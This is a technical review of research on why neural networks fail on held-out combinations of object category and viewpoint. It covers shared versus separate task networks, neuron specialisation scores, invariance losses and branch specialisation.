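The agreement indicates that when a network succeeds on a held-out combination, its neurons tend to respond as they do to the rest of the row or column. This is informative because the final layer could have recovered the right answer from neurons with irregular profiles. But the agreement describes the success more than it predicts it. A test of prediction would compute the score from training cells alone and compare it with accuracy on the held-out cells. It would also have to use the same number of cells at each level of diversity,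 because a row with two training cells tends to have a smaller range than a row with four, and so a higher invariance score.

The evidence is also correlational, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge, and a cleaner score would not change that. Data diversity changed both accuracy and invariance at once. More combinations in training could improve accuracy and make neurons more invariant by separate routes, and the two would still rise together. Madan and colleagues use stronger wording in the abstract of the 2020 version, where they describe better generalisation as "facilitated by" greater selectivity and invariance. In the opening statement of his thesis, Madan likewise treats invariant representations as the means by which diverse data improves generalisation.

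Comparing networks that differ in some other respect, with diversity held fixed, can remove diversity as a common cause. The team could do this with its existing experiments because it had trained networks that learned category and viewpoint together, and pairs of networks that learned one each, on the same images.

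## 2020 to 2022: training one network on both tasks weakens specialisation

Madan and colleagues found that, on combinations missing from training, networks that learned both tasks did worse than pairs of networks that learned one each. The networks that learned both also had less specialised neurons. Earlier research had given good reason to expect them to do better, because since the 1990s researchers had reported that a network often learns a task better if it learns related tasks at the same time, an approach called multitask learning.

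### The case for learning tasks together

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small networks to choose a steering direction from a strip of 32 pixels showing a simulated road. Some networks had steering as their only output. Others had eight more outputs, including the number of lanes and the positions of the road's edges, and all nine outputs shared 16 hidden units. With the same training images, the extra outputs reduced the steering error by 16% compared with the best single-task result and by 28% compared with the average one. On images of doors from a robot's camera, joint training cut the error by 24% for locating the doorknob and by 31% for telling single doors from double ones.

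Caruana attributes the gain to features that related tasks share. Steering and finding the edge of the road both require detecting the edge, so both tasks train a hidden unit that detects it, and noise in the two sets of labels partly averages out. To check that the extra labels were responsible, Caruana shuffled them among the images so that they no longer matched. The networks had as many outputs as before, but the gain disappeared.

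Caruana also trained one network on 120 artificial functions of six variables, with rules such as "if A is above one half, give B, otherwise give C". The more variables two outputs had in common, the more they relied on the same hidden units, while outputs with none in common had a slight tendency to rely on different ones. Training can therefore begin to divide a shared layer between unrelated tasks without instructions, as it later did with category and viewpoint.

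For objects and viewpoints, the evidence was more mixed. In *Convolutional Models for Joint Object Categorization and Pose Estimation*, Elhoseiny, El-Gaaly and colleagues (2015) compared four designs based on AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. They tested the designs on tabletop objects photographed on a turntable and on Pascal3D+, a collection of everyday photographs. A viewpoint prediction counted as correct if it was within 22.5 degrees of the true viewpoint.

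| Design | What the two tasks share | Tabletop: category | Tabletop: viewpoint | Pascal3D+: category | Pascal3D+: viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Nothing | 89.6% | 69.6% | 84.0% | 47.3% |
| Early branching | The convolutional layers | 89.9% | 71.5% | 83.0% | 51.8% |
| Late branching | Everything except the output layer | 91.5% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 48.4% |
| Cross-product | Everything, with one output per combination | 80.7% | 63.5% | 76.4% | 49.4% |

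Sharing the convolutional layers improved viewpoint accuracy on both image sets but lowered category accuracy on Pascal3D+ by a point. Some of the improvement may have come from different starting weights rather than from sharing. In the parallel design, the later layers of the viewpoint network started from weights trained to name objects, which Elhoseiny and colleagues think hurt its performance. The early-branching design started those layers from random weights.

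Zhao and Itti (2016) found a larger gain in *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information*. They trained AlexNet to name ten categories of toy, photographed on a turntable from 88 viewpoints, and tested it on toys outside the training set. Category accuracy was 78.5% when the network learned only categories and 83.7% when it also learned viewpoints. It reached 84.8% when the viewpoint output also had direct connections to the earlier convolutional layers. Zhao and Itti removed the viewpoint parts before testing, so the compared networks were the same size.

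### Shared, Separate and Split networks

Madan and colleagues compared two main designs. The Shared network is one ResNet-18 whose convolutional layers serve both tasks, followed by fully connected layers for each task. The Separate network is two ResNet-18s, one for category and one for viewpoint, with no layers in common. Three Split networks fall between these designs. ResNet-18's convolutional layers are grouped into four blocks, and Split-1, Split-2 and Split-3 use the first one, two and three blocks, respectively, for both tasks before dividing into a branch for each task.

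On new images of in-distribution combinations, Shared did as well as Separate or slightly better, in line with the earlier work. On out-of-distribution combinations, Separate was much more accurate on all four main image sets. It was also more accurate on category and viewpoint individually.

Boix told Zewe that the team at first took the result for a bug, and needed several weeks to accept that it was real.

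The team tested the Split networks on the toy vehicles and the cars. Accuracy on held-out combinations fell gradually as the two tasks shared more blocks, so the drop doesn't come from one particular layer.

### Controls

A Separate network has twice as many neurons as a Shared one, which might have explained its advantage. The team therefore varied the number of neurons per layer in experiments on the car images. The last column of this table shows the number of neurons in the final convolutional layer, totalled across both branches for the Separate networks.

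| Network | Neurons per layer, compared with ResNet-18 | Neurons in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Same | 512 |
| Shared-Wide | Double | 1,024 |
| Shared Four Times | Four times | 2,048 |
| Separate | Same, in each of two networks | 1,024 |
| Separate Half | Half, in each of two networks | 512 |
| Separate One Fourth | A quarter, in each of two networks | 256 |

Doubling the width barely changed the accuracy of the Shared network. Separate One Fourth still clearly beat Shared Four Times on held-out combinations, with an eighth of the neurons. It had an even smaller fraction of the weights, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer depends on both its input and output channels. Halving the width leaves about a quarter of the weights, so by a rough calculation the smaller network had less than a hundredth as many as the larger one.

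Shared-Wide could in principle do everything that Separate does. If all the weights between the two halves of its neurons were zero, and each task's final layer used a different half, it would be two ResNet-18s side by side. Training doesn't reach this better solution even though it is available, so a shortage of neurons is an unlikely cause. The problem seems to lie in how training adjusts the shared weights.

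The gap also remained when the team changed the number of training images. It appeared with the four other convolutional designs (ResNeXt, WideResNet, Inception v3 and DenseNet), with the two rotation-handling networks (a Spherical CNN and an Icosahedral CNN), and on the UIUC 3D and MNIST-Rotation datasets. Separate networks did better in tests with new car models and new directions.

In another control, Madan and colleagues trained a network with shared layers on one task and then on the other, starting from the features learned on the first. Separate still performed better whichever task came first, so learning the tasks at different times was not enough to remove the disadvantage of sharing layers.

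### What dilution is

Boix told Zewe that some neurons in jointly trained networks are "diluted", meaning that they do not specialise in one task. In the measurements, dilution means that the median specialisation score in the last convolutional layer is lower in a Shared network than in a Separate one, for both category and viewpoint neurons.

Dilution is distinct from the number of neurons of each kind. A Shared network's neurons usually split about evenly between the two kinds, so a network of normal width has about 256 of each, compared with 512 in Separate. If the proportions stay the same in Shared-Wide, it has about as many of each kind as Separate, but its held-out accuracy is hardly better than the ordinary Shared network's.

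On the car images, the Shared network lost much more invariance than selectivity. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a neuron's response is a mixture of a pure category signal *c*, which is 1 for the Thunderbird and 0 for other cars, and a pure viewpoint signal *v*, which is 1 for the side view and 0 for other views:

r = (1 − m) · c + m · v

Here *m* is the share of the viewpoint signal. On a grid of five cars by five viewpoints, the formulas for the scores give:

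| Share of viewpoint signal, *m* | Selectivity to category | Invariance to viewpoint | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Invariance falls about twice as fast as selectivity. But a neuron that responds mainly to one combination of category and viewpoint also loses more invariance than selectivity, so we can't tell from the scores alone which kind of dilution has occurred.

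The distinction matters because mixtures like these need not harm accuracy. Suppose one neuron's response is A = 0.6c + 0.4v and another's is B = 0.4c + 0.6v. Then 3A − 2B = c, so a final layer with weights of 3 and −2 could recover the category signal, even for a Thunderbird at an angle missing from training. A neuron that responds only to frontal Thunderbirds is more harmful because it stops responding when the car turns. The poor accuracy of Shared networks on held-out combinations suggests that at least part of the dilution is of this second kind, or that training doesn't find the weights that would undo the mixing.

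Earlier measurements by Zhao and Itti seem to contradict the finding of dilution. For each unit, they calculated the entropy of its responses across categories and across viewpoints. Entropy is low when responses are concentrated on a few cases and high when they are spread evenly, so a category neuron should have low entropy for category and high entropy for viewpoint. They then correlated the two entropies across all the units in a layer. A more negative correlation indicated a clearer separation between category and viewpoint neurons. The networks that learned both tasks had a clearer separation than the network that learned only categories.

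This correlation reflects differences between the units in a layer, whereas the specialisation score describes each neuron on its own. A layer containing only excellent category neurons would have high specialisation scores, but its units would be too alike to produce a strong negative correlation. Zhao and Itti also had no network trained on viewpoint alone. Their result is therefore compatible with dilution, because adding a viewpoint task brings viewpoint neurons into a layer even if the neurons there are less specialised than those in two separate networks.

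### Why sharing might weaken specialisation

Madan and colleagues suggest that shared layers have to preserve features for both tasks. In the category branch of a Separate network, differences between the front and side of a car are irrelevant, and each layer can remove some of them. The Shared network has to keep these differences for its viewpoint output, so information about the angle reaches the last convolutional layer, where it can also influence category neurons. The Split networks fit this account, since a later division leaves each branch fewer layers in which to discard irrelevant information.

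An alternative explanation is that the two tasks' gradients conflict and partly cancel in the shared weights, as in the explanation of interference in the 1989 networks. Caruana notes that when two tasks are unrelated, the gradients from one can act as noise for the other. This explanation fits the Split networks equally well, because sharing more blocks means that more weights receive conflicting gradients. It also explains more directly why Shared-Wide does no better, even though the layer has room for both kinds of feature.

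One experiment by Zhao and Itti is some evidence against a lasting conflict between the tasks. They took a network trained on both tasks and trained it further on category alone. If corrections from the viewpoint task had been interfering with category learning, category errors should have fallen once those corrections stopped, but the error rate on new toys stayed about the same. However, all 88 viewpoints were in the training set, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on held-out combinations of category and viewpoint. It also can't rule out that a conflict early in training had already steered the network towards a different solution.

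Another of Caruana's experiments suggests a third explanation, in which the tasks' gradients align. He constructed two tasks that each had two possible solutions, with one solution common to both tasks. Networks trained on one task found its two solutions equally often, but networks trained on both usually found the common one. A neuron that responds to frontal Thunderbirds is like the common solution because it provides evidence for both "Thunderbird" and "front", whereas a category neuron helps only with "Thunderbird". Joint training might therefore favour neurons that respond to single combinations of category and viewpoint, which work well on in-distribution combinations and fail on the rest. Neither Caruana nor Madan and colleagues tested this idea.

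Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the two tasks' gradients during training. If they multiply the two gradient values for each shared weight and add up the products, a negative total means the tasks conflict overall. If conflict causes dilution, removing the opposing parts of the gradients should raise the specialisation scores. If the scores stay low, researchers could use the neurons' response grids to distinguish the remaining two explanations. If the preservation account is right, a category neuron should respond more strongly to its preferred angle for every car. If joint training favours single combinations, its response should peak in one cell of the grid.

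The experiment on task order could have helped explain why ordinary joint training does badly, since learning two tasks at different times avoids conflicting corrections. But Madan and colleagues don't specify whether the shared layers could still change while the network learned the second task. If they could, the second task may have overwritten features that the first one needed. If they couldn't, the second task had to rely on features learned for the first, which may have lacked information it needed. Either problem would explain the poor result, so the experiment doesn't settle why ordinary joint training does badly.

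### Which combinations the studies tested

The older gains and the newer loss are easier to reconcile when the tests are set side by side.

| Study | What was new in the test | Held-out combinations of category and viewpoint? | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana | New images from the same source | No | Lower error on most tasks |
| Elhoseiny and colleagues, tabletop objects | New objects and a new camera height | No | Small and mixed |
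| Zhao and Itti | New toys | No | Category accuracy up by 5 to 6 points |
| Madan and colleagues, in-distribution | New images | No | Equal or slightly better |
| Madan and colleagues, out-of-distribution | New combinations | Yes | Much worse |

The test by Elhoseiny and colleagues was harder than usual, because they trained on images from camera elevations of 30 and 60 degrees and tested at 45. But the viewpoint the network had to report was the object's rotation on the turntable, and the training images showed every category through the full turn. A neuron that responded to one combination of category and rotation could therefore still be useful in the test. Such a neuron could also be useful for Zhao and Itti's new toys, because the network had learned from other toys of the same category at all 88 viewpoints.

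These studies also differ in their starting weights and the amount of training data. Elhoseiny and colleagues started from networks trained on a large photograph collection, while Madan and colleagues started from random weights. Zhao and Itti had about 655,000 training images, compared with 70,000 for Madan and colleagues' toy vehicles. The most convincing comparison is therefore within Madan and colleagues' study, where the same trained networks ranked differently depending on which combinations the test images showed.

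### Joint training in 2025 and 2026

In recent work on other tasks, joint training still often helps on standard tests, but not reliably. *UniFlow-RS* (2026) reports that adapting a model for satellite and aerial images to six tasks together gave a combined score of 68.45, compared with 67.48 when each task had its own adapted version. Scores improved on five of the six tasks. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026), joint training made the model better at separating foreground objects from their background but severely reduced its accuracy at locating points on the human body in three dimensions.

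*Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) examines whether models trained on simple images can solve harder versions of the same problems. Training on three tasks together helped with reading tables and navigating grids but hurt performance on visual analogies.

The clearest gain on unfamiliar views comes from robotics. *ViewPACT* (2026) describes a system that learns to control a robot arm from camera images and, during training, also learns to predict the positions and orientations of objects and of the robot's gripper. From camera viewpoints not used in training, its average success rate over five tasks was 37.4% when trained without these predictions, 55.2% with predictions for objects only, and 78.4% with predictions for both objects and gripper.

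This doesn't contradict the result for cars. The test held out camera viewpoints, not particular pairings of object and viewpoint. The relationship between the tasks also differs, because gripping an object depends on its position and orientation, so learning to predict these provides features that the main task can use, whereas a network naming a car has to give the same answer however the car is turned.

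## 2020 to 2026: attempts to produce specialised neurons on purpose

If specialised neurons enable a network to handle new combinations of category and viewpoint, producing more of them should raise accuracy on those combinations, even with the same training images. Training a separate network for each task raises the specialisation scores, but it also changes the architecture. In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) instead used a single ResNet-18, trained it only to classify images by category, and changed how they trained it.

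### Three changes to training

The team used four grids of images, each at three levels of data diversity.

| Image set | Grid | Training images | Viewpoints per category in training (low, medium, high diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Positions | 9 digits × 9 positions | 54,000 | 2, 4, 8 |
| iLab-Orientations | 6 toy vehicles × 6 directions | 18,000 | 2, 3, 5 |
| CarsCG-Orientations | 10 car models × 10 directions | 3,400 | 2, 5, 9 |
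| MiscGoods-Illuminations | 5 household objects × 5 kinds of lighting | 800 | 2, 3, 4 |

The last set varies the lighting instead of the viewpoint. The ten directions in the car set cover a full turn in steps of 36 degrees, twice the step in Madan and colleagues' car images. Sakai and colleagues ran every method five times in each setting, drawing the training combinations at random each time. The baseline networks went through the training set 100 times. At low diversity, their accuracy was 20 to 70 percentage points lower on out-of-distribution combinations than on in-distribution ones.

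One change was to train for 1,000 passes instead of 100. In-distribution accuracy had levelled off by 100 passes, but accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations often kept rising slowly. The usual advice is to stop when in-distribution accuracy levels off, or earlier, because a network can start to fit accidental details of its training images. Training stopped at 1,000 passes for practical reasons, as the longest runs took about a week.

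Another change concerned batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's inputs. During training, it gives each channel a mean of zero and a standard spread over a small batch of images. For testing, the network uses running averages from training instead. If *v*(*t*) is a channel's mean in batch *t*, the running mean *m* is:

m(t) = β · m(t − 1) + (1 − β) · v(t)

The momentum β sets how far back this average reaches. At 0.99, the default in the software the team used, a batch's influence halves after 69 more batches, compared with about seven at 0.9. Sakai and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.99 and found the default too high in almost every case. With a better value, out-of-distribution accuracy fluctuated less from one pass to the next.

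In standard batch normalisation, training uses each batch's own mean and spread, so changing β has no effect on the weights and can't produce new features. A lower value probably helps because a higher one averages over more batches, including some from before the latest weight changes. An outdated mean shifts the point at which a neuron's response rises above zero, which could stop the neuron from responding to some views of an object.

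The remaining method targets invariance directly. It adds a penalty, the invariance loss, to the usual classification loss:

L = −log p(correct category) + λ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of the last ReLU layer's 512 responses to a training image *x*, and *x′* is another training image of the same category, chosen at random. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the two images show a Thunderbird from the front and from the side, a neuron that responds with 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other adds 0.64 to the squared distance, while a neuron that responds with 0.9 to both adds nothing.

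The penalty has two weaknesses. When the training images show each car from only two directions, about half of the random pairs show it from the same direction, and these pairs do not train the network to ignore the angle. The network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more invariant. If it halves all 512 responses, the penalty falls to a quarter of its value, and the final layer can compensate by doubling its weights.

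### How much accuracy improved

Longer training at high diversity produced the largest gain on out-of-distribution combinations, 22.2 percentage points. Gains on the toy vehicles were small. Across 12 settings (four image sets at three levels of diversity), the best single method for each setting beat the baseline in 11. Using all three methods together beat it in only 5, and Sakai and colleagues advise against combining them.

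That advice may be too general. The team had chosen the settings for each method separately, and those settings may not suit all three methods together. In a further test on the car images, using a different network (WideResNet) and smaller images, the combination beat the baseline at every level of diversity. This test also included PGI and CMMD, two existing methods that encourage invariance between groups of training images. The table shows the median out-of-distribution accuracy over five trials.

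| Method | 2 directions per car | 5 directions | 9 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| Longer training | 34.0% | 71.5% | 80.9% |
| Tuned batch normalisation | 30.4% | 71.4% | 78.0% |
| Invariance loss | 30.9% | 69.8% | 79.9% |
| All three together | 34.9% | 67.1% | 84.0% |
| PGI | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| CMMD | 31.3% | 64.0% | 79.5% |

Longer training adds 5 to 9 points here, while increasing the directions per car from two to nine adds about 50. Data diversity therefore matters far more than any of these methods. Differences of a few points are also uncertain because results varied widely between trials. With five directions per car, the baseline ranged from 40.6% to 71.1%.

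Sakai and colleagues probably made the methods look better than they are by choosing the settings with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy in a reserved trial. They left that trial out of the reported results, but someone who has only the biased training images couldn't choose settings this way. They also tried more settings for some methods than for others, with five learning rates for the baseline and longer training, 25 combinations of settings for tuned batch normalisation, and 100 for the invariance loss. The best and second-best settings usually differed by less than 3 points, but in one case they differed by 15.

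### Whether higher scores brought higher accuracy

Sakai and colleagues also computed specialisation scores for category in the last ReLU layer. They summarised each network by the upper 20th percentile of its scores instead of the median, since a network may need only some specialised neurons. Across all image sets, levels of diversity and methods, this number had a correlation of 0.891 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Most of that correlation could come from differences in diversity, which was already known to raise both specialisation and accuracy, so comparing each method with the baseline in the same setting is more informative.

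| Method | Accuracy rose | Score rose | Accuracy rose where the score rose | Accuracy rose where the score did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tuned batch normalisation | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance loss | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 29 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that higher scores strongly drive the gains in accuracy. The results for the invariance loss support this best, since accuracy rose every time the score did, but the evidence overall is modest. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as the one between 23 of 26 and 6 of 10 would occur about 8% of the time if score and accuracy were unrelated. The test also treats the 36 cases as independent, although the three methods share the same baselines.

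Longer training fits the explanation least well. It produced the largest gain, but it raised the score in only six of the twelve settings, and accuracy rose in four of the other six. Sakai and colleagues suggest that another mechanism may have raised accuracy in those four, or that the score may not measure all of the specialisation.

The scores again cover the whole grid, including the held-out cells, so a neuron's failure on a held-out view can lower both the score and accuracy. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) separated the held-out cells from the rest in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, a follow-up that shares two authors with Sakai and colleagues' study. Their networks classified corrupted images of handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces. Each training image had at most one of six corruptions, such as blur, noise or a 90-degree rotation, and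 each test image had two to six.

Mason and colleagues computed one invariance score from the training corruptions alone. For the handwritten characters, this score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on the new mixtures of corruptions. Another score, which measured how closely a neuron's response to a mixture matched its response to one of the corruptions in it, correlated strongly with accuracy. Results for the other images were mostly similar, though in networks with ordinary training the first score correlated positively with accuracy on everyday objects. In this experiment, invariance to familiar conditions was a poor predictor of invariance to new ones. The same may be true of viewpoints, although blurring an image or adding noise is very different from turning a car.

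Mason and colleagues also tried to induce invariance, with a loss that penalises differences between a network's responses to the same image under different corruptions. The loss compares only the pattern of responses, not their size, so a network can't reduce it just by shrinking its responses. It raised both invariance and accuracy on mixtures only slightly, so this was a weak test of whether invariance helps. A network with a separate module to undo each corruption did better in almost every comparison, but it had an advantage because the researchers specified which corruptions each test image contained.

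### Controlling selectivity alone

The invariance loss leaves selectivity to the classification loss. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity and left invariance alone. They measured each neuron's selectivity with essentially the same ratio as Madan and colleagues, (P − R) / (P + R), where *P* is the average response to the preferred class and *R* the average response to the rest. They averaged this ratio over the neurons in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, and put the result into the loss:

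L = −log p(correct class) − α · (average SI)

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The team trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. With α at zero, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy on new images was 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

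A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, needed even less selectivity. The researchers could reduce its selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing only 2 percentage points of accuracy.

A penalty on selectivity might reduce it in single neurons but not in weighted sums of several neurons. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for its most selective weighted sums. These also became less selective as the penalty grew.

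These results seem to conflict with those of Sakai and colleagues, who found better accuracy where neurons had higher specialisation scores. But selectivity without invariance is a different target, as two invented neurons show. Suppose the images show several cars from five angles:

- A combination neuron responds with 1 to the front of a Thunderbird and with 0 to everything else. Its average for the Thunderbird is 0.2 and its average for the other cars is 0, so its selectivity is (0.2 − 0) / (0.2 + 0) = 1.
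- A category neuron responds with 0.9 to the Thunderbird from every angle and with 0.1 to the other cars. Its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

A reward for selectivity alone therefore favours the combination neuron, which doesn't help the network recognise a Thunderbird seen from the side. The specialisation score would rank the combination neuron lower because its invariance is zero. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether rewarding selectivity made neurons silent for most images and found that it didn't. At α = 0.7, when accuracy had already dropped, most neurons still responded to at least 80% of images. That check doesn't show whether a neuron's response to its preferred class depended on the viewing angle.

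The two studies also used different kinds of test images. Leavitt and Morcos used new photographs from the same source as the training images, with no held-out combinations of class and viewpoint. A follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), tested the networks on photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions. ResNet-18's accuracy on these was 13.5% without the extra term and 17% when the term penalised selectivity at α = −2. Rewarding selectivity either had no effect on accuracy or lowered it. However, lower selectivity made the networks more vulnerable to small pixel changes designed to fool them.

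### Branches and experts

Researchers can also divide a network into parts, instead of changing the loss, and see whether each part specialises. In the gated experts of 1991, a signal for the current task guided the division. Later networks have divided without such a signal, but mostly by properties other than category and viewpoint.

InceptionV1, a network from 2014, has layers made of four parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that similar features are often in the same branch. In one layer, all 30 features related to curves are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The chance of this under random placement is less than one in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white are in a single small branch. A branch in a later layer appears to specialise in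 complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry.

Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes this. If the early part of a branch happens to detect curves, the later part can easily build features from them. Training then strengthens the early curve detectors because the later part uses them. The branches may also expose a division that exists without them. The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 have no branches, yet colour neurons and black-and-white neurons in the first layer tend to connect to different neurons in the second.

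*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports the nearest thing to a viewpoint branch. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's responses using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one of InceptionV1's middle layers, the branch with the largest filters mainly contains features for animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left or right. In later layers, the corresponding branch contains features for particular species and breeds. The pose features respond only to animals, however, so they aren't viewpoint neurons. The evidence is limited to selected examples, and features aren't always confined to one branch. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found that some features had as much as 80% of their representation in one branch, while many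 others were probably spread over several.

InceptionV1 was trained to classify objects, not viewpoints. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021) describes small networks trained on two tasks. Given an image of a Gabor patch, which is a blurred patch of stripes, they were trained to output the angle of the stripes and either their average colour or their size. One network had a convolutional branch, which suits the angle task, and a fully connected branch, which suits averaging colour. The researchers tested what each branch did by switching off the other.

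The split was complete in all ten runs. On the angle task, the convolutional branch alone had an average error of 0.0074, the same as the whole network. The fully connected branch alone had an error of 0.3367, the same as the network with both branches off. Two identical branches also tended to divide the angle and size tasks between them, though less completely, so the split doesn't require branches with different strengths.

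Specialisation also depended on the training schedule. The branches still specialised when the network switched between angle and size after every pass through the data, but both branches contributed to both tasks when it switched after every ten passes. Learning the tasks at nearly the same time therefore encouraged specialisation, whereas joint training weakens it in Madan and colleagues' Shared networks. This is possibly because each branch has its own layers, so the network can learn a task in one branch without changing the weights in the other. The study didn't test combinations missing from training, so it doesn't show whether specialisation helped with those.

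Splitting a network into branches doesn't guarantee that each branch will specialise. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman found that dividing a network's structure into modules generally ensured specialised functions only when the division was extreme. Branches can also specialise in features unrelated to any task label. In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022), branches of image-generating networks separated pictures of animals into components such as fur.

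Modern mixtures of experts have a gate that sends each image to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, built one from a ResNet. Three shared convolutional blocks processed each image, and the gate then chose two of 4, 8 or 16 experts for the remaining processing. Unlike the 1991 gate, this one received image features and no task signal. The network had no category labels either. It learned to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs, while a penalty discouraged overuse of a few experts.

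The main division, between animate and inanimate things, recurred across ten training runs from different random starting weights. This is closer to a division by category than by viewpoint, but the experts were not simply category detectors. Tangtartharakul and Storrs sent every image through every expert, regardless of the gate's choice, to find which images produced the strongest responses. One expert seemed to respond most strongly to deer in the original set of photographs. In a broader set covering 1,854 kinds of object, it responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer pictures also had. The images the gate sent to an expert were also a poor guide to which images it responded to most strongly. The study didn't test whether any expert was tuned to viewpoint.

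### Keeping viewpoint information as well

Sakai and colleagues trained only on category, so they did not try to induce viewpoint neurons. Their invariance loss would discourage such neurons, because a neuron that responds to side views of every car adds to the penalty whenever a pair shows the same car from the front and from the side. A corresponding loss for viewpoint neurons would pair different cars seen from the same direction.

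No published study appears to have set out to produce both category and viewpoint neurons in one network and then scored the neurons individually. The closest recent work, *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025), assigns the two roles to groups of neurons. It splits each image patch's features into two parts. A loss makes the first part similar for different versions of an image. The network uses the second part to reconstruct transformed versions of the image, so that part has to retain information about the transformation. This falls short of producing viewpoint neurons because the transformations act on a flat picture, so they don't reveal a new side of the object, and because nothing requires the second part to respond in the same way to different objects.

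Networks also easily lose information about pose, meaning an object's position and orientation. *EquiCaps* (2025) describes a capsule network, which uses groups of neurons to represent an object's pose alongside its identity. The researchers used several trained networks to find the pictures whose internal features were most similar to those of a given picture. Only EquiCaps and one other capsule network returned objects in a matching pose, even though some of the other networks had also been trained to keep track of rotation.

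Another approach builds invariance into the architecture. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) introduces Attribute Invariant Networks, which handled new combinations of familiar attributes significantly better than standard architectures while adding few parameters.

*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment with an invariance penalty in a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. Some of the model's features should be the same for every camera, while others should differ because each camera has its own view of the scene. When the researchers applied the penalty to both groups, a measure of the difference between views fell to 0.18 within 2,000 training steps, and the predicted images blurred towards an average of the views. When they applied it only to the features that should be the same,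 the measure stayed near 0.98. In a classifier that has to report both category and viewpoint, Sakai and colleagues' penalty would probably also have to apply to only some of the 512 neurons, leaving the rest free to respond to the angle.

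## 2021 to 2026: how tolerance to viewpoint forms and spreads during training

Tolerance to viewpoint can emerge across layers, over the course of training, and across objects. In a trained network, responses depend less on viewpoint in later layers than in earlier ones. During training, neurons change what they respond to from one pass through the images to the next. Tolerance that a neuron acquires from objects seen from every side may also extend to objects seen from only a few sides. Madan and colleagues measured networks only after training and found that scores rose from layer to layer, so evidence about changes during training and the spread between objects must come from other studies.

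### From layer to layer

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, traces one way a layer can make its output more tolerant than its input, though to changes in size instead of viewing angle. ResNet-18 consists of blocks of layers, and each block adds its input to the result of its own computation. In some channels, the input responds to a small version of a feature, such as a spotted texture, and the block's own result responds to a larger version, so their sum responds to both. In two of the intermediate blocks, about 18% of the channels met Longon's criteria for this pattern.

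Longon then replaced these channels' responses with their averages, which removes the information they carry. Accuracy on enlarged photographs fell slightly but consistently more than when Longon did the same to randomly chosen channels, after allowing for the difference on normal photographs. Adding responses could in principle also join the front and side views of a car, but Longon tested only changes in size.

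### Selectivity in the first pass through the images

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. After each of 90 passes through the training data, they measured every channel's selectivity on 50,000 other photographs, using Leavitt and Morcos's ratio.

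Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass in all four groups of layers. In the first three groups it fell over the next few passes and then levelled off, while in the last group it stayed high. The last group most closely matches the layer that Madan and colleagues scored, so selectivity to category probably appears early there too.

A change that appears early in ImageNet training, within the first pass, could take most of the training in Madan and colleagues' car networks. One pass through ImageNet covers more than a million photographs, whereas the car networks processed 680,000 images in total over 200 passes.

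To find out when the selective channels mattered, Ranadive and colleagues ran the same test at different stages of training. They switched off more and more channels in each group, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from switching them off in random order.

| Layers | Switching off selective channels early in training | Later in training | Compared with random channels |
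|---|---|---|---|
| First three groups | More harmful, though less clearly so in the second group | Less harmful | Less harmful at every stage |
| Last group | Harmful | Still harmful | More harmful |

The researchers also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty on selectivity to the first three groups, at a strength of α = −20. Applying it from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but starting it after the first pass or later barely changed accuracy.

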